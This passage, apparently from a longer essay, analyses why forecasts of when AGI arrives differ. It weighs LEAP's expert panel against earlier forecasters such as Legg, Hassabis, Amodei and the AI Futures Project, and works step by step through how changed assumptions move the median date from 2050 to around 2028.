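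The choice of cases can also make either early or late predictions look bad. Predictions with early dates expire first, so a list of expired predictions consists mostly of dates that were too early. A list of recent AI achievements draws attention to dates that were too late, because those predictions have only just been proved wrong, while the ones that were too early failed before then. Tournaments and panels avoid much of this bias by fixing the questions and dates in advance. Their forecasts on AI benchmarks have mostly been too low.

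### What the errors imply for AGI

Forecasters have underestimated some aspects of AI, but Todd and most others correctly expected it to have little visible effect on employment and economic output by late 2026. Patel has argued that AI is becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, while its usefulness grows only at the pace expected by people with long timelines. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest's results largely support this, though revenue may be an exception.

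However, the correct forecasts about jobs and output are weak evidence for late AGI, because someone who expects AGI in 2030 could also have expected normal employment in 2026. AI revenue and the use of AI at work are more informative because they had already begun to change, and both grew faster than forecast. Todd reports that most LEAP participants expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

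People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how well the scores indicate progress toward AGI. Underestimating benchmark scores is a large error if Lifland is right, but a small one if Erdil is right that benchmarks are a poor guide to that progress.

LEAP's median expert dates were 2030 for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI, about four and 24 years away as of spring 2026. If the software milestone takes one year instead of four, the effect on the AGI date depends on whether the expert also overestimated the later waits. If the other 20 years are for work that has little to do with software, such as learning from slow feedback in other professions, AGI would arrive only three years earlier, in 2047. If the expert overestimated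 every wait by the same factor, the 24 years would shrink to six and AGI would arrive in 2032.

The record supports at least the smaller correction. The larger correction requires faster progress in work that benchmarks do not cover well, where forecasters have few results to learn from. Revenue growth suggests that AI is becoming useful faster than forecasters expected, but companies can earn a lot from AI that helps with part of a job and still needs a person for the rest.

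## Why some researchers give earlier dates than the median expert

Most of the evidence about AI progress is public, so the median LEAP expert has largely seen the same data as the forecasters who expect AGI within a few years. Those forecasters include heads of AI companies and independent researchers, and their reasoning varies.

### Four early forecasters

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has said for more than a decade that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He told Patel in 2023 that he had reasoned from the exponential growth of computing power and data. He first made the forecast before today's language models existed, so excitement about them can't have produced it. On November 25, 2026, he gave a provisional 65% chance that minimal AGI, which he defines by comparison with a typical human, would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028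 a 65% shot* (2026).

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast more. In August 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, "possibly the lower end of that". By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He also proposes an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only the physics of 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity. Few people could pass it, so his standard is far above Legg's. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome, so his date depends partly on how fast he thinks researchers will overcome them.

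Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, forecasts that AI will be better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He bases this on the recent rise in AI's abilities, and told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that extending the trend leads to those years. Anthropic's official position is close to his. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027.

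Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes judging this prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot automate AI research or any of the other kinds of work the prediction implies. The post predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, and its author expected the prediction to fail.

Paul Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He means AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and he expects a rapid intelligence explosion to produce it. His forecast leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer, so his median could be 2028 or considerably later.

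### Milestones and methods

If different definitions caused the gap between early and late forecasters, the gap would close once everyone forecast the same event. LEAP's "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 is close to a shared question. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* treats the scenario as the nearest match, though inexact, to company leaders' claims.

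On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose that description in 2030 and 28% to choose the slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. So the experts had read a description much like the leaders' forecasts and did not believe it. Differences in definition explain some of Legg's early date, because minimal AGI requires only typical human ability, but they can't explain the AI Futures Project's early date, because TED-AI is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI.

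Differences in method seem to matter more. In their written explanations, LEAP panelists who expected fast progress often extended recent trends. One used METR's time horizons to project AI that does weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Panelists who expected slow progress looked for limits, such as energy and training data, or used base rates. When forecasting AI's chances on the Millennium problems, many of them pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Most panelists who gave AI a high chance did not discuss that figure.

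LEAP gives panelists historical figures with its questions, but these panelists disagreed about what to conclude from them. One expert saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought the previous three years had been "qualitatively immense" and that the next five could bring highly autonomous systems.

This evidence shows that method and forecast are correlated, but not which influences the other. Someone who already expects AGI soon has a reason to trust a steep trend. Extrapolation alone also doesn't produce a date of 2027, since METR's simpler model extends trends and its median for near-complete automation of AI research was 2032.

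### Weight on automated research

People who expect AI to speed up its own development should also expect superhuman AI soon after human-level AI. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 on how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, or within 30 years, of reaching human level.

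| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 15% | 90% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 5% | 50% |

The most-cited researchers thought a fast feedback loop was very unlikely. People at AGI conferences thought it was more likely, but their median estimate was only 15%. These figures are too old to show what either group thinks now, but they show that the two groups disagreed before the current evidence existed.

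Many of LEAP's panelists who expected rapid progress mentioned recursive self-improvement. A participant in the online dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* describes being persuaded by *AI 2027* in particular. It argues that language models can lead to superintelligence without improving at everything, as long as they keep improving at the abilities that an intelligence explosion requires. Someone who accepts this can disregard many of the models' weaknesses that lead others to give late dates.

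The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier wave of LEAP questions designed around the loop, so the experts who took part also knew the idea before the panel gave AGI a median date of 2050.

One expert's point about bottlenecks suggests why they might discount it. Automating part of the economy makes the remaining parts more important, just as dramatic growth in world shipping would make a bottleneck in the Suez Canal much more costly. There may be thousands of bottlenecks that nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up. Another expert wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it".

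### Time and inside knowledge

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys, or about eight minutes per question. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per survey, but superforecasters predicted slightly slower progress than the experts did. This suggests that more thought doesn't lead to earlier dates.

This is a weak test because an extra 46 minutes is very little compared with the months the AI Futures Project puts into its forecasts. But the project's history doesn't show that more work leads to earlier dates either. Its forecasts moved later in December 2025, mainly because it had improved its model.

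In LEAP, industry staff were not systematically more optimistic than other experts, even though inside knowledge would be expected to make them so. LEAP compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists two groups at a time. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

However, many of the industry panelists had no access to the best unreleased models. Only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The industry panelists also answered in 2025, too early to have seen much of the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic.

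METR's visit to Anthropic is better evidence that inside knowledge matters. Outsiders gained access and reported faster progress than most forecasters had expected, which led several people to change their predicted dates for AGI.

In an earlier case, Hassabis said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and would do so within 12 to 18 months. LEAP's panelists who gave AI a high chance of solving one often cited this as strong evidence, while the others mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate publicity. One of the others quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who thought AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. An OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem 20 months after Hassabis's remark. His timing was nearly right, but the result doesn't show that his private information was good, because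 the model wasn't Google DeepMind's.

### Selection and incentives

Differences in who chose to respond could have biased LEAP's forecasts toward early dates. Of respondents to its first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. These differences could also have biased the forecasts toward later dates, because staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents.

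*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, along with age, experience and several other traits, and the typical forecast did not change. Neither kind of selection is therefore likely to explain much, at least for the questions in the first three waves, which did not include the AGI date.

Selection has a stronger effect on which individuals become known for their forecasts. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to start an AI company or a forecasting project, and a date of 2027 makes a better headline than 2050. Any large group also includes people with extreme views. A tenth of LEAP's experts gave AI at least a 95% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another tenth gave it 15% or less. Quoting only the first group would make its members seem to have special insight.

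Company leaders also benefit financially if investors believe that AGI is near, and several panelists discounted the leaders' forecasts for that reason. But this incentive doesn't seem to be the main cause of early dates, since the AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI and its dates are among the earliest. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but he wants the companies to pause progress on algorithms until they have better security, which is unlikely to attract investors.

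Other incentives are harder to rule out. The AI Futures Project argues for a pause in AI development, and an early date makes a pause seem more urgent. Academics may have the opposite incentive. A professor who predicts AGI in 2027 could look foolish in little more than a year, but one who predicts 2050 wouldn't face that risk for decades. LEAP offers prizes for accuracy, but a prize can't do much to encourage accuracy in a forecast that nobody can check for 24 years.

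### From 2050 to 2027, one assumption at a time

A rough calculation shows how much each disagreement moves the forecast. It starts from LEAP's median of 2050, which is 24 years after the panelists answered in spring 2026, and changes one assumption at a time.

Replacing LEAP's AGI milestone with TED-AI raises the required ability, which should make the date later. It also removes the vote by panelists, the cost limit and the requirement that the system be on sale, which should make the date earlier. If these effects cancel out, the date stays at 2050.

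The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, reports that eight forecasters at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Adding their forecast to the AI Futures Project's dates moves the medians 7 to 9 months later. Removing a similar allowance from LEAP's date would bring it to about 2049. LEAP's actual allowance could be larger, since governments have more time to act if AGI is decades away.

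Newer evidence suggests that the experts' date for eight-hour software tasks is about three years too late, which makes their predicted wait about four times too long. Correcting only that date moves the AGI date to 2046, while dividing every wait in their forecast by four moves it to early 2032.

**Feedback loop.** Suppose progress toward AGI is now twice as fast as the experts assumed, as METR estimates for Anthropic's models. If it stays at that pace, the waits remaining in December 2026 are cut in half. If the pace also doubles every year, then t years from now AI will have made this much progress, measured in years at the old pace:

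2 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

Progress that would take 5.2 years at the old pace, until early 2032, would then take 1.5 years, and progress that would take 19.4 years, until 2046, would take 2.9 years.

| Assumption added | Date if experts were wrong only about software | Date if every wait was too long | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LEAP's median) | 2050 | 2050 | Survey |
| The milestone is TED-AI | 2050 | 2050 | Judgment |
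| No deliberate slowdown | 2049 | 2049 | Forecasts of near-term delay, extended by judgment |
| Evidence since spring 2026 | 2046 | 2032 | Measured software trend; its relevance to other work is judgment |
| Progress stays twice as fast | 2036 | 2029 | METR's estimate for one company; applying it to all work is judgment |
| The pace also doubles every year | 2029 | 2028 | Judgment |

If the pace doubled every six months instead, the earlier branch would reach TED-AI in January 2028, close to the AI Futures Project's forecast. The calculation may count some evidence twice, since faster AI research is one reason software abilities have improved so quickly.

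The last assumption changes the date most. If progress starts at twice the old pace and the pace doubles every year, LEAP's date moves from 2050 to early 2030, with no other changes. Removing the chance of a slowdown moves it only about a year earlier. Two people can therefore agree about definitions, politics and recent benchmark results and still give dates 20 years apart, because only one of them expects the speed-up to continue and to reach all kinds of work.

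The experts' argument about bottlenecks is an objection to this assumption. Suppose that half of the remaining 19.4 years in the 2046 branch is spent waiting for things that AI research can't speed up, such as results from hospitals and courts. Then TED-AI can't arrive before 2036, however fast the research becomes. No one has yet measured that share.

### Whether early forecasters are independent

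When several people give similar dates, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached those dates separately than if they copied one another or relied on the same source.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how 15 forecasts have moved since 2023, including those from Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Most moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved later, including those from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Todd's moved earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch applies one definition to all the forecasts, the automation of most purely cognitive work, and concedes that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters.

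Shared evidence can explain much of this pattern. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited METR's new tasks and the latest models as reasons for their April change, and other forecasters could see the same results. The chart also exaggerates the agreement in early 2026 because it leaves out people who saw no reason to change their forecasts.

LEAP's panelists were less uniform. When they estimated AI's impact by 2040 for a second time in spring 2026, after seeing the same year of news, some sharply raised their answers and others sharply lowered them. The comparison is loose because the question was about impact rather than the date of AGI.

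There is also direct evidence of social influence. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits to expecting superintelligence in decades after talking to some colleagues, and in less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo or another friend. Three of the people on FutureSearch's chart, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, also worked together on *AI 2027*.

A standard formula shows how much such connections matter. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of this many independent forecasters:

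n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 15 forecasters provide about as much information as two independent ones. Even if the correlation is only 0.1, the 339 experts in LEAP's first three waves provide about as much as ten. These correlations are hypothetical, because nobody can measure the errors in AGI forecasts before AGI arrives.

The largest shared shift in forecasts came in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and notes that some posted about feeling physically ill at the results. Forecasters who changed their dates a lot because of METR's report should have at least partly reversed that change when OpenAI published much smaller estimates of AI's benefit less than two weeks later.

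Mowshowitz offers a less suspicious explanation for much of the movement, which is that many people were updating late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months. He thinks the direction is right but that some people have overreacted, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Both explanations are probably true of some people, and neither is flattering. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, because any foreseeable change belongs in today's forecast. Forecasters can still honestly revise in the same direction several times if the news keeps surprising them in the same way. But if Mowshowitz is right, the news in November did not much surprise anyone who had been paying attention.

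### Whom an outsider should believe

The best argument for deferring to the median expert is that the median doesn't depend on any one person, model or company. LEAP's panel includes economists and AI policy specialists as well as computer scientists and industry staff, and its superforecasters independently gave a similar date. But most panelists answer quickly, and their forecasts have usually underestimated AI's abilities.

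People who specialize in forecasting AI do far more work and publish their assumptions, so others can find errors, as titotal did. Their confidence can still mislead. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group had barely changed its dates and felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's estimate was far above what the group's model had predicted.

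Company staff know about unreleased models, which should help most with forecasts for the next year or so. Todd estimates that their six-month predictions typically took one to three times as long as predicted to come true. If the same applied to Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years, it would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. Nobody knows whether this pattern holds for forecasts several years ahead.

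Inside knowledge also helps less with the most important disagreement, which is how long AI will take to learn what a good surgeon or judge knows. A researcher at Anthropic can see how much AI speeds up AI research, but has no special insight into this question. The doubts of experts in other fields therefore deserve more weight here than on the pace of AI research.

An outsider doesn't have to choose one group, and can average the groups' probabilities instead. Averaging their dates would be a mistake, because the midpoint of 2028 and 2050 is 2039, a year that neither side's reasoning favors. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows development down. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the project is broadly right should therefore put the chance of TED-AI by then, on the same condition, at about 12% or more,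 even if every other view they take seriously puts it at zero.
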